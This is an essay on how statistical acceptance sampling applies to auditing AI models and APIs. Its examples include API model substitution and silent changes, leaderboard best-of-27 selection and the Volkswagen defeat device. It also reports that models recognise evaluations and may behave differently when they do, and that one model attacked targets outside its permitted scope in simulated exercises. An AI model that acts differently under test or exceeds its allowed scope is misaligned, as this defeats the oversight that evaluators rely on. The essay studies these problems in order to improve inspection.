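| A trained model | The models that one training procedure produces when a developer repeats it | it fails a stated evaluation | A whole training run, plus the evaluation | The procedure usually produces models that pass |
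| An output | The outputs that a model gives to a stated population of requests | it fails a stated standard, for instance by explaining how to build a weapon | Often a fraction of a cent to generate, and much more to judge | Few outputs fail under these conditions of use |

A pass in one row does not carry over to another. A dataset of a billion records can pass a strict plan with 500,000 of them (0.05%) defective, and the sample does not show what a model will learn from those defective records.

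The choice of unit also affects how serious a failure looks. Suppose a model explains how to build a weapon once in a million requests. If the unit is an output, one unit in a million is defective and the lot will pass almost any sampling plan. If the unit is a trained model, and the standard forbids any such explanation, the model is defective.

Chips and records are in finite lots that exist before the inspection. Trained models and outputs come from a process that may continue, so a claim about future units depends on the process staying the same. For trained models the sample is also tiny, because developers rarely repeat their largest training runs. A single model that passes shows only, with 95% confidence, that no more than 95% of the models from that procedure would fail. (How much repeated runs differ is part of the question of how stable AI development is.)

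### Copies are not like coins

A mint strikes each coin separately, so a jury has to test many coins to learn how much they vary. A model's weights are a file, which copying normally reproduces exactly. An operator can check a copy by computing its *hash*, a short code that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. If the hashes match, whatever a tester learns about one copy's weights is true of every copy. The copies then have an *intraclass correlation* of 1. This measures how alike the units of a lot are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all good or all bad together). If the copies are run in the same way, asking a thousand of them a question is no more informative than asking one copy a thousand times.

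The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, drew a similar distinction for conventional software. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) describes software manufacturing as "reproduction that can be easily verified"; the hard part is getting the original program to meet its specifications. Most software problems come from design and development, whereas hardware quality also depends on manufacturing. Programs also follow different paths for different inputs, which can hide a defect until long after release. For these reasons, the FDA considers testing alone insufficient in most cases and also asks for design reviews and a controlled development process. Reviewers of an AI model have less to examine because nobody wrote its weights line by line.

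One copy is therefore enough to establish what the weights are, but not how the model behaves on every input. Llama 3, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined in *Model Equality Testing*, has a vocabulary of 128,256 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts.

Identical weights don't guarantee the same answer to the same prompt. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server usually picks one at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is. The probabilities also fluctuate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks and got slightly different probabilities each time. They attribute such fluctuations to other requests that the server processes in the same batch and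 to differences between the machines that handle successive requests.

### Checking a copy from outside

Most users of large models have no file to check. They send requests to a provider's API, an interface through which programs submit text and receive answers. Gao and colleagues devised a test for people in this position, provided they can run a trusted reference copy of the model somewhere else. The auditor:

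1. collects answers to a fixed set of prompts from both the reference copy and the API, for example ten answers to each of 25 prompts;
2. compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which they have the same character;
3. adds the average similarity within the reference sample to the average within the API sample, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two samples;
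4. rejects the API if the result is larger than chance would explain, judging this from many simulated audits in which both samples come from the reference copy.

If the API and the reference produce the same distribution of answers, the result should be close to zero. A low result doesn't prove that the distributions are the same, because the comparison can miss some differences.

In summer 2024 the team audited 31 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider), covering four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four of Perplexity's, while every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, as the paper discloses.)

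This test measures conformity, like an assay against a trial plate, and failing it does not mean the answers are bad. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But across providers, the measured distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming problems.

### Compressed and fine-tuned versions

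Providers often *quantize* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. The result is a different file, so under the definition above it is a defective copy unless the provider declares it as a separate version. In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77% chance of detecting quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text), though it was much less likely to detect the 16-bit version. An inspector would still have to sample a quantized model's outputs to find out whether they fail more often than the original's.

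The same holds for *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code. After one pass through the examples, the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles had changed enough for their test to detect the difference more than half the time. A certificate for the original model therefore doesn't automatically cover a derivative, even on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning.

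A test for changes can also be too sensitive for this purpose. Chauvin and Le Merrer's method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which often makes no practical difference to users. As with the sovereigns of 1848, an inspector has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

### Honest variation and deliberate substitution

Honest providers also serve the same weights with different settings. They choose their own temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees, and add a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore compares an endpoint with a range of legitimate configurations. It scores each answer by how improbable its words are under the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations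 too improbable. This is an acceptance plan in which the unit is an answer, n is 200 in the main tests, and the acceptance number is the lowest that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every one of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

None of the 26 honest endpoints in the evaluation failed more than 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the plan detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated on the same range of honest configurations, never did in the main comparisons, but the adaptation was TokenRhythm's own, so a better one may exist. Detection also depended on who served the model. With ordinary user requests, the plan caught an older Qwen model 69% of the time when one company served it, and never when the model's developer did.

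A dishonest provider can make the task harder by substituting a model at random or evading benchmarks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers both tactics. According to Ristea and Mavroudis's *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), it concluded that software tests alone do not reliably detect subtle substitutions. Auditors can respond by making an audit look like normal traffic. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) works on natural queries and needs only one request per prompt. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses stored fingerprints of 16 models to identify which one is answering, and estimates the share of requests that go to a substitute.

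Substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 endpoints at three resellers, and 11 did not match the fingerprint of the advertised model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the resellers. The team chose popular services and doesn't generalise to the rest of the market. It also warns that an endpoint that passes once may not pass later.

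### The same name, a different system

Official services also change, often without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were in models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The team had contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none gave details.

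In the follow-up *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied, so even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. For one of the eight, the changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

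A dated version name doesn't settle what counts as a lot either. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of the codes that OpenAI's API returns to identify the configuration behind each answer. Over two months in 2026, the dated model gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different codes, and the most frequent accounted for only 10% of answers. Yet Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had found no change in the same model between June and December 2025. The periods differ, but both findings could be true even of the same period. A code can change without noticeably affecting the answers, and constant switching among many configurations looks like steady noise when a test compares one day with the next.

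### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, with what it calls "strict equivalence standards", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them:

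- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on Google's chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- Also from 25 August, a software update exposed a compiler fault on the same chips, which sometimes eliminated the most probable next token.

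The routing fault is the only one for which Anthropic published the share of requests or users affected. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident page, had described the share on 9 September only as "a small percentage". These figures are based on affected requests, many of which may still have received good answers.

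How likely an auditor was to encounter the fault depended on when and where the auditor tested. The last column below assumes 299 requests drawn independently at random:

| Sonnet 4 requests | Share sent to the wrong servers | Chance that all 299 avoid the fault |
|---|---|---|
| At first, from 5 August | 0.8% | 9% |
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | practically zero |
| Through Amazon's Bedrock service, at its peak | 0.18% | 58% |
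| Through Google's Vertex AI service | under 0.0004% | over 99.8% |

An auditor who used Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed a problem that was widespread among Anthropic's direct customers. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that later requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so 299 requests from one conversation would have been little better than one. An auditor who did reach a faulty server still had to notice that something was wrong. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

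### Changed prompts and tools

In spring 2026 Claude Code got worse again, but anyone who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong, because the API was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the product. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but one test in a broader set later showed that it lowered performance by 3%.

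These changes don't matter if the unit is a copy of the weights, since every copy was still the right one, but if the unit is an output, each change started a new lot. New tools can also change what counts as a defect. A command to delete files is harmless as text in a chat window but may be a serious failure if the model has a tool that executes it.

### What a certificate must name

Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim about a system *bound* if the name it uses leads to the same configuration wherever and whenever people rely on the claim. By their account, a configuration includes the weights, system prompts, tools, sources the model can search, misuse filters, settings, software and hardware. A certificate that says only "this model is safe" is unbound. One for outputs would have to look more like this:

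> An inspector randomly drew 299 of the requests that customers sent to the Example chat service between 1 and 7 March. The service was running weights with hash H, system prompt 12 and a web search tool, on version 4 of its server software and one type of chip. None of the 299 outputs gave instructions for building a weapon. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of that week's outputs gave such instructions.

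A certificate for AI outputs specifies the unit (an output), the lot (a week's outputs), the configuration and the conditions of use. A certificate for another unit needs the same four items, although some are simpler. For a copy of the weights, the hash identifies most of the configuration, and the conditions of use hardly matter.

The certificate should also state which changes end it. The FDA asks developers to re-establish a program's validation after any change, even a small one, with an amount of retesting that depends on an analysis of the change. Its own records gave it good reason: of 242 recalls of medical devices for software failures between 1992 and 1998, 192 were due to defects that came in with changes after release. (This doesn't show what share of changes cause trouble, because nobody recalls a device after a harmless update.)

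If a service switches configurations all the time, applying this rule strictly would leave almost no certificate valid for long. The alternative is to certify a stated set of configurations and sample from all of them, but a bad configuration can then go unnoticed in the overall failure rate. Suppose 16% of requests go to servers where 5% of outputs fail, and the rest go to servers where 0.1% of outputs fail. The overall failure rate is 0.88%, which meets a 1% limit, but customers whose requests keep going to the first group face a rate five times the limit. Each configuration that might behave differently should therefore be a separate lot with its own sample.

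Customers also need a way to check whether the certified configuration is still the one answering them. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two methods. With *attestation*, secure hardware signs each answer together with a record of the weights and settings that produced it. This requires the provider's cooperation and would be expensive at commercial scale. Behavioural fingerprinting works without that cooperation but gives only a probability that the system is the same, and a provider that recognises the test prompts can tune a changed system to pass.

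## Who draws the sample, and whether it is random

The example certificate for a chat service is based on 299 requests that an inspector drew at random. If the provider had picked the requests, all 299 outputs could have been harmless however bad the rest of the week's outputs were.

*Random selection* means that every unit in the lot has a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample, and that the producer can neither predict nor influence which units are chosen. The formulas for acceptance plans also require every possible set of n units to be equally likely. Suppose a mint keeps its coins in ten equal bags, and an inspector picks one bag at random and tests every coin in it. Each coin has a one in ten chance of being tested, but only ten samples are possible, and the inspector learns about only one bag.

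Units may also have unequal chances of being drawn, as long as the inspector knows those chances. A drawn unit that had a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000 units in the estimate, and one that had a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100. This weighting keeps the estimated share of defective units right on average, although the simple formulas no longer give the risks.

People often use other kinds of sample. A *convenience sample* consists of whatever is easiest to reach, such as the top layer of a crate or the questions in a public benchmark. A *representative sample* resembles the lot in chosen features, such as the mix of languages in customers' requests. It can also be random if the inspector draws at random within each language. If someone picks the requests by judgement instead, the sample may differ from the lot in some other feature, which may be the one that causes defects. In a *producer-chosen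 sample*, the producer picks the items used to judge its own lot.

### The step that fails

The hypergeometric formula gives the share of all possible samples that would pass. That share is the probability of acceptance only if every possible sample is equally likely to be drawn. When this holds, the inspector needs no assumption about how the producer made or arranged the units, because the draw is the only source of chance.

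If a lot of 10,000 units contains 100 defective ones, a random sample of 299 will include no defective units 4.7% of the time. A producer who can tell good units from bad and chooses the sample will pass every time, even if 9,701 of the units are defective, because the 299 good ones are enough to fill the sample.

A much milder bias also makes a bad lot more likely to pass. Suppose the staff who draw the sample tend to skip units that look odd, so a defective unit is half as likely to be drawn as a good one. In a large lot with 1% defective, only about 0.5% of the units drawn will be defective, and the 299-test plan will accept the lot 22% of the time instead of 5%. If a defective unit is a tenth as likely to be drawn, the plan will accept the lot 74% of the time. A bigger sample makes the estimated defect rate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

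### The Pyx as a design problem

At the Trial of the Pyx, the producer, the Royal Mint, makes the first draw. *The Trial of the Pyx Order 1998* prescribes no method for this draw and requires no outside witness. The Mint takes coins from every batch, so it cannot favour a good month, but it could still favour good coins within each batch.

The later safeguards protect the sample after that point. The seal makes it harder to swap coins on the way to the trial, but the Mint's own staff seal the packets. The Order requires them to do so only before the coins leave for the trial, which permits a long gap between selection and sealing. The jury's count relies on a figure that the Mint also supplied. The verdict in *Trial of the Pyx 2013* (2013) also refers to accounts of the Deputy Master. If such accounts give the number of coins issued, the jurors can check whether the Mint set aside enough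 coins, but not which ones.

The jury's own selection from the packets achieves more. Because the Mint doesn't know which coins the jurors will assay separately, to cheat it would have to fill whole packets with good coins rather than put a few on top. That wouldn't be very hard when an issue of a million gold coins yields a sample of only 100. A coin's chance of being tested is its chance of entering a packet multiplied by the chance that a juror then picks it, so the jurors can't test a coin that had no chance of entering a packet.

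How much it matters who chooses the coins depends on the producer's motives. According to Stigler, some early documents put the Master "at risk in life and limb", which gave him a strong reason to pick good coins, and under the procedure of 1280 the Changer took the coins from the heap instead of the Master. Today's Mint has little to gain from cheating, and anyone who buys a sovereign can weigh it. The jury could easily remove the remaining risk by taking some coins from banks itself, but the Order leaves the choice to the Deputy Master.

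### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of language models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

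Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could test several unreleased variants there under code names and keep the scores private. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for vision. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place. (Most of the team worked at Cohere, a smaller competitor.)

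A developer who publishes only the best score will gain even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each score contains an independent, normally distributed error. The chance that one score stays below x standard deviations above the average is Φ(x), the area under the bell curve to the left of x, so the chance that all 27 do is

**P(best score is below x) = Φ(x)^27**

For x = 1, this is 0.841^27, or about 1%. It reaches 50% at x = 1.95, and on average the best score is 2.0 standard deviations too high.

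To see how many points that might be, the team submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

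Arena replied, correctly, that the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. A gap of 17 points is about what chance would produce, but a developer that publishes its highest score benefits from such chance differences.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score's standard deviation is about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations, or about 14 points, too high. Most of the simulated gain would therefore have to come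 from real differences between variants, and a developer who releases a better variant deserves the higher score.

Arena also said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. For developers that had tested more than ten variants at once, it promised to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private variants but treats a score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after the release. New votes help because their errors are unrelated to the developer's choice of variant. But they remove the bias fully only if the old votes are left out. If the operators pooled 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the bias would remain. Singh and colleagues asked for stricter rules, under which Arena would publish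 every score, allow no withdrawals, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time.

None of this helps if a developer tests one model and releases another. Arena's first score for Llama 4 was for a model from outside the lot released to the public. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

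### A product that detects the test

The Volkswagen emissions case shows that drawing units at random may not be enough, because a product can behave differently when it is being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests. The software used signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test it switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

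An inspector could have drawn any number of these cars at random and found every one clean on the official test. They all ran similar software, so testing more cars added almost nothing. The important sample was of driving conditions, and the official test used a fixed, published routine that the producer could program for. The lot here was all the driving that owners would do, and ordinary journeys had no chance of entering the sample.

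Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing only three cars, two of them Volkswagens. They put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on public roads. One of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted the deception after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

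### Models that recognise an evaluation

A similar problem can arise even if no engineer programs a language model to detect tests. Models learn a great deal about what tests look like, and developers call a model's ability to recognise one *evaluation awareness*. This ability invalidates a test only if the model also behaves differently when it recognises the test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of AI use into tests and real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Because the models were asked to look for tests, the scores don't measure how often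 they would notice one unprompted. The records of real use came from public collections, which may differ from any company's actual traffic.

Other evaluators measure how often a model's written reasoning, before it answers, mentions that it may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often recognised them as tests (also quoted in Willison, 2025). The company wrote that it did not trust the set to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

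In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, the independent evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's highest effort, the share was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, partly because it had only three days to test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because a model recognised its tests too often.

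How much evidence is lost depends on how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Suppose it always behaves well in those cases, and recognises 41% of tests at random. Only about 176 of 299 clean tests then provide evidence about real use, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.7%. An inspector could bring the bound back to 1% with 508 clean tests. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its output, so the inspector may undercount the tests it recognises. If it recognised 99% of them, only about three of the 299 would provide evidence about real use.

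Excluding the tests that the model remarks on only partly solves the problem, because the remaining tests may be unusual. Tests of extreme situations matter most and are probably the easiest to recognise. Tests can also make a model look more reckless than it would be in a real situation, because it may take more risks when it believes nobody can get hurt. In some of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated security exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, but the institute could not yet tell how much this had influenced the model's actions.

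### What an inspector can do about it

Taking the draw away from the producer is the obvious first step, but the inspector needs a complete list of the units and usually only the producer has one. The order of events then matters:

1. The producer fixes the list, for instance a log of all outputs from one week, and gives the inspector its hash, so that any later change would show.
2. The inspector generates random numbers that determine which units to test.
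3. The producer hands over those units, and any that are missing count as defective.

If the random numbers were drawn before the list was fixed, the producer could arrange the list around them. Random sampling cannot select units missing from the list, such as unlogged outputs or chips that a data centre's owner has not declared. To find those, the inspector must compare the list with records that the producer doesn't control, such as customers' bills. The inspector also needs access to confidential material, which companies are reluctant to give.

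If the sample is drawn only after production is complete, the producer cannot take special care over the units it knows will be tested. For a model, the equivalent is to fix the weights before the evaluation starts. Arena now requires a developer that shows a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one shown, and removes the model from the ranking if they differ. The drawback of waiting is that any fault is found when it is most expensive to fix, and the tests may delay the release.

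Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training a model on the answers. This is hard to do, because a developer that serves its own model receives every question an inspector sends, so the questions need regular replacement. Training on such data can raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this benchmark has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes, and it does little against evaluation awareness, because a question can look like a test even if the model has never seen it.

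Unannounced checks help when a producer behaves well only while it expects an inspector. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model on one day in ten, and the inspector checks on days chosen independently at random, 29 checks give a 95% chance of including at least one day when the substitute is in use. To catch the substitution, the checks must look like ordinary traffic, and each must be good enough to recognise the substitute. After the Volkswagen case, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions, but not what the tests would be. Even if the company doesn't know when a check will happen, its model may recognise the check if the prompts look artificial.

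Samples from real use deal with that problem most directly, since there is no test to recognise, but they are harder to control and judge. The European Union has required road tests for new types of car since 2017, and at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because road measurements are less certain. Sampling real use of AI also requires protecting customers' privacy, and by the time an inspector sees a bad output, somebody has already received it.

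OpenAI tried to get round the delay by replaying old work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra produce a new final step with simulated tools. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replays (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The replays were fairly realistic. Another model, asked to pick the genuine record from each pair, chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Still, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, against 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI regards the results as better evidence about internal use than about what customers will encounter.

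## What a sample shows when production is stable, and when it is not

An inspector who draws 299 units at random from a large lot and finds none defective can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of that lot is defective, however the producer made it. Buyers usually want to know about the next lot too, but none of its units could have been drawn. If the producer switches to a bad raw material overnight, every unit in tomorrow's lot may be defective without affecting the conclusion about today's.

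In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, Deming (1975) called a study *enumerative* if somebody will act on the material studied, and *analytic* if somebody will act on the process behind it to improve future output. A merchant who assays samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it needs an enumerative study. A farmer choosing between two varieties of wheat needs an analytic one, because the choice affects future harvests. Deming distinguished the two by asking whether testing everything would settle the question. Testing all the ore would settle its price, apart from measurement error, but next week's output would remain uncertain even if all of last week's were tested.

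In an enumerative study, more sampling can reduce the error to any desired level. Deming argued that nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, because there is no data on future conditions. An airline wrote to him that nine aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" by the time they entered service. He asked how past tests could cover every condition the aircraft would meet.

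To extend a result from one lot to the next, the inspector needs some link between them, which knowledge of the subject can provide. In Deming's example of a railway that carried iron ore pellets, two years of tests showed little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average load per car. The engineers and accountants relied on this in later years because they were confident it would continue, though statistical theory could not have established that it would. If successive batches tend to be alike, the results from neighbouring batches also help, and the statistician D. R. Cox worked out how to use them to judge the batch between. Most of the theory assumes that the link is a stable process.

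### What makes a process stable

In a *stable process*, every unit independently has the same probability p of being defective. Factories check for stability with a *control chart*, which Walter Shewhart of Bell Laboratories devised in the 1920s. A worker plots the share of defective units in successive samples and calculates from the output how much that share would vary by chance. The chart's limits are usually three standard deviations either side of the average. For samples of 200 units from a process with 4% defective, the standard deviation is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200), or 1.4 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 8.2%. Seventeen defective units in one sample (8.5%) would suggest a *special cause*, such as a worn tool.

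A stable process can still be a bad one. A machine that turns out 4% defective units year after year is stable, and its operator can do nothing about the 4%. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) calls the causes of defects that remain in a stable process *common causes*. These are faults of the system, such as hasty design or poor light, that only managers can correct. From experience, Deming attributed about 85% of trouble to them.

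Deming also warned that stability "is not a natural state for a manufacturing process". Factories achieve it by removing special causes one by one. Until then, he wrote, a manufacturer cannot make rational predictions about its product or costs.

### Mood's theorem

Stability has an awkward consequence for acceptance sampling, which the statistician Alexander Mood proved in 1943. Suppose a lot of N units contains D defective ones. A random sample of n units contains d of them, and the untested remainder contains the other u = D − d. If the process is stable, D follows the binomial distribution. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, derives the result by multiplying the chance of a lot with D defective units by the chance that the sample takes d of them:

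**P(d and u) = C(N, D) p^D (1 − p)^(N − D) × C(n, d) C(N − n, u) / C(N, D)**

The fraction is the hypergeometric formula in an equivalent form. C(N, D) cancels, and because D = d + u, the rest separates into two parts:

**P(d and u) = [C(n, d) p^d (1 − p)^(n − d)] × [C(N − n, u) p^u (1 − p)^(N − n − u)]**

The first factor in brackets is the binomial probability of d defective units among the n tested, and the second is the binomial probability of u defective units among the N − n untested. Since the joint probability is the product of the two, d and u are independent. The expected defective share of the untested units is p whether the sample contains no defective units or five.

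The general case takes even less algebra. The covariance between two units of the same lot is p(1 − p)r, where p is now the average share of defective units over many lots and r is the intraclass correlation. There are n(N − n) ways to pair a tested unit with an untested one, so

**Cov(d, u) = n(N − n) p(1 − p) r**

The number of defective units per lot has variance Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r). If lots vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, r is positive, and a sample with more defects than expected suggests that the untested units also have more. If lots vary less, r is negative, and such a sample suggests that the untested units have fewer than expected, because more of the lot's defects are already in the sample.

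*Statistical Quality Control* gives an example in which a stable process averages 4% defective units, and an inspector tests five units from each lot of 50 and rejects the lot if any of the five are defective. The chance that all five are good is 0.96^5, or 81.5%, so the inspector rejects 18.5% of lots. Accepted lots average 3.6% defective, because the five tested units are good and the other 45 average 4% defective. The untested units in rejected lots also average 4% defective, so rejecting a lot doesn't protect the buyer from worse goods.

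The same plan gives very different results if lots vary more or less than that, even with the same 4% average:

| How the lots vary | Lots rejected | Defective among untested units of accepted lots | Defective among untested units of rejected lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lot has exactly two defective units | 19% | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| Stable process, 4% defective | 18% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Four lots in five are perfect, the rest come from a process with 20% defective | 13% | 1.5% | 20% |

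In the top row, the inspector rejects the lots whose unsampled items are better. In the bottom row, production is not stable, so the plan works as its users hope.

### What a sample adds to a known defect rate

Some critics claimed more than follows from the theorem. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, quotes a 1987 book by Gabriel Pall, which says that acceptance sampling "does not lead to statistically valid conclusions about the lot itself". Barnett was answering a similar claim in a magazine article, that a sample independent of the remainder contains no information about the lot. This is wrong because the lot includes the sample. For a stable process, testing n of the lot's N units removes a share n/N of the variance in the lot's total number of defective units, because the tested units are no longer unknown. The correlation between the number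 of defective units in the sample and the number in the whole lot is √(n/N). Testing five units out of 50, for example, removes a tenth of the variance.

The independence of sample and remainder also matters only to someone who already knows p. Suppose a buyer thinks a new supplier's process is equally likely to make 0.1% or 5% of units defective, and therefore expects 2.55%. The chance that 100 tested units all pass is 90% if the rate is 0.1% and 0.6% if it is 5%. If they all pass, the buyer should expect only about 0.13% of the untested units to be defective. The supplier, which knows its own rate, learns nothing about the untested units from the same tests.

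### Deming's rule: test everything or nothing

Deming concluded that sampling lots from a stable process is a waste of money. Let k₁ be the cost of testing one unit and k₂ the cost of letting a defective one through, for instance the cost of dismantling and repairing the finished product. If the inspector tests n units of a lot of N, the average cost is

**n k₁ + (N − n) p k₂**

Replacing a defective unit costs the same whenever someone finds it, so that cost doesn't affect the choice of plan. Each additional test changes the expected total cost by k₁ − pk₂. This amount is the same for every unit, so the cheapest plan is to **test everything if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and nothing if it is smaller.** The inspector can't do better by deciding after a first sample whether to test the rest, because by Mood's theorem the untested units have the same expected defect rate whatever the sample contained.

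SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two examples from Deming's *Out of the Crisis*. A television manufacturer paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit, and a defective circuit in a finished set cost $30 to repair. Testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. The actual rate was 0.015%, but the company tested every circuit and lost almost 30 cents on each, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents, and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction saved money.

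The rule holds for many more plans than the simple ones here. It requires that units be independent and share one defect rate, and that the total cost be the sum of the costs for individual units. Under those conditions, what the inspector learns about one unit doesn't change the expected cost of testing or skipping another. The tests can be imperfect, as long as their errors are independent.

Even a buyer who tests "nothing" must inspect enough incoming material to know that the supplier's process remains in control, according to SPC for Excel. The buyer uses these tests to check whether p has changed, not to accept or reject individual lots.

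### Objections to the premises

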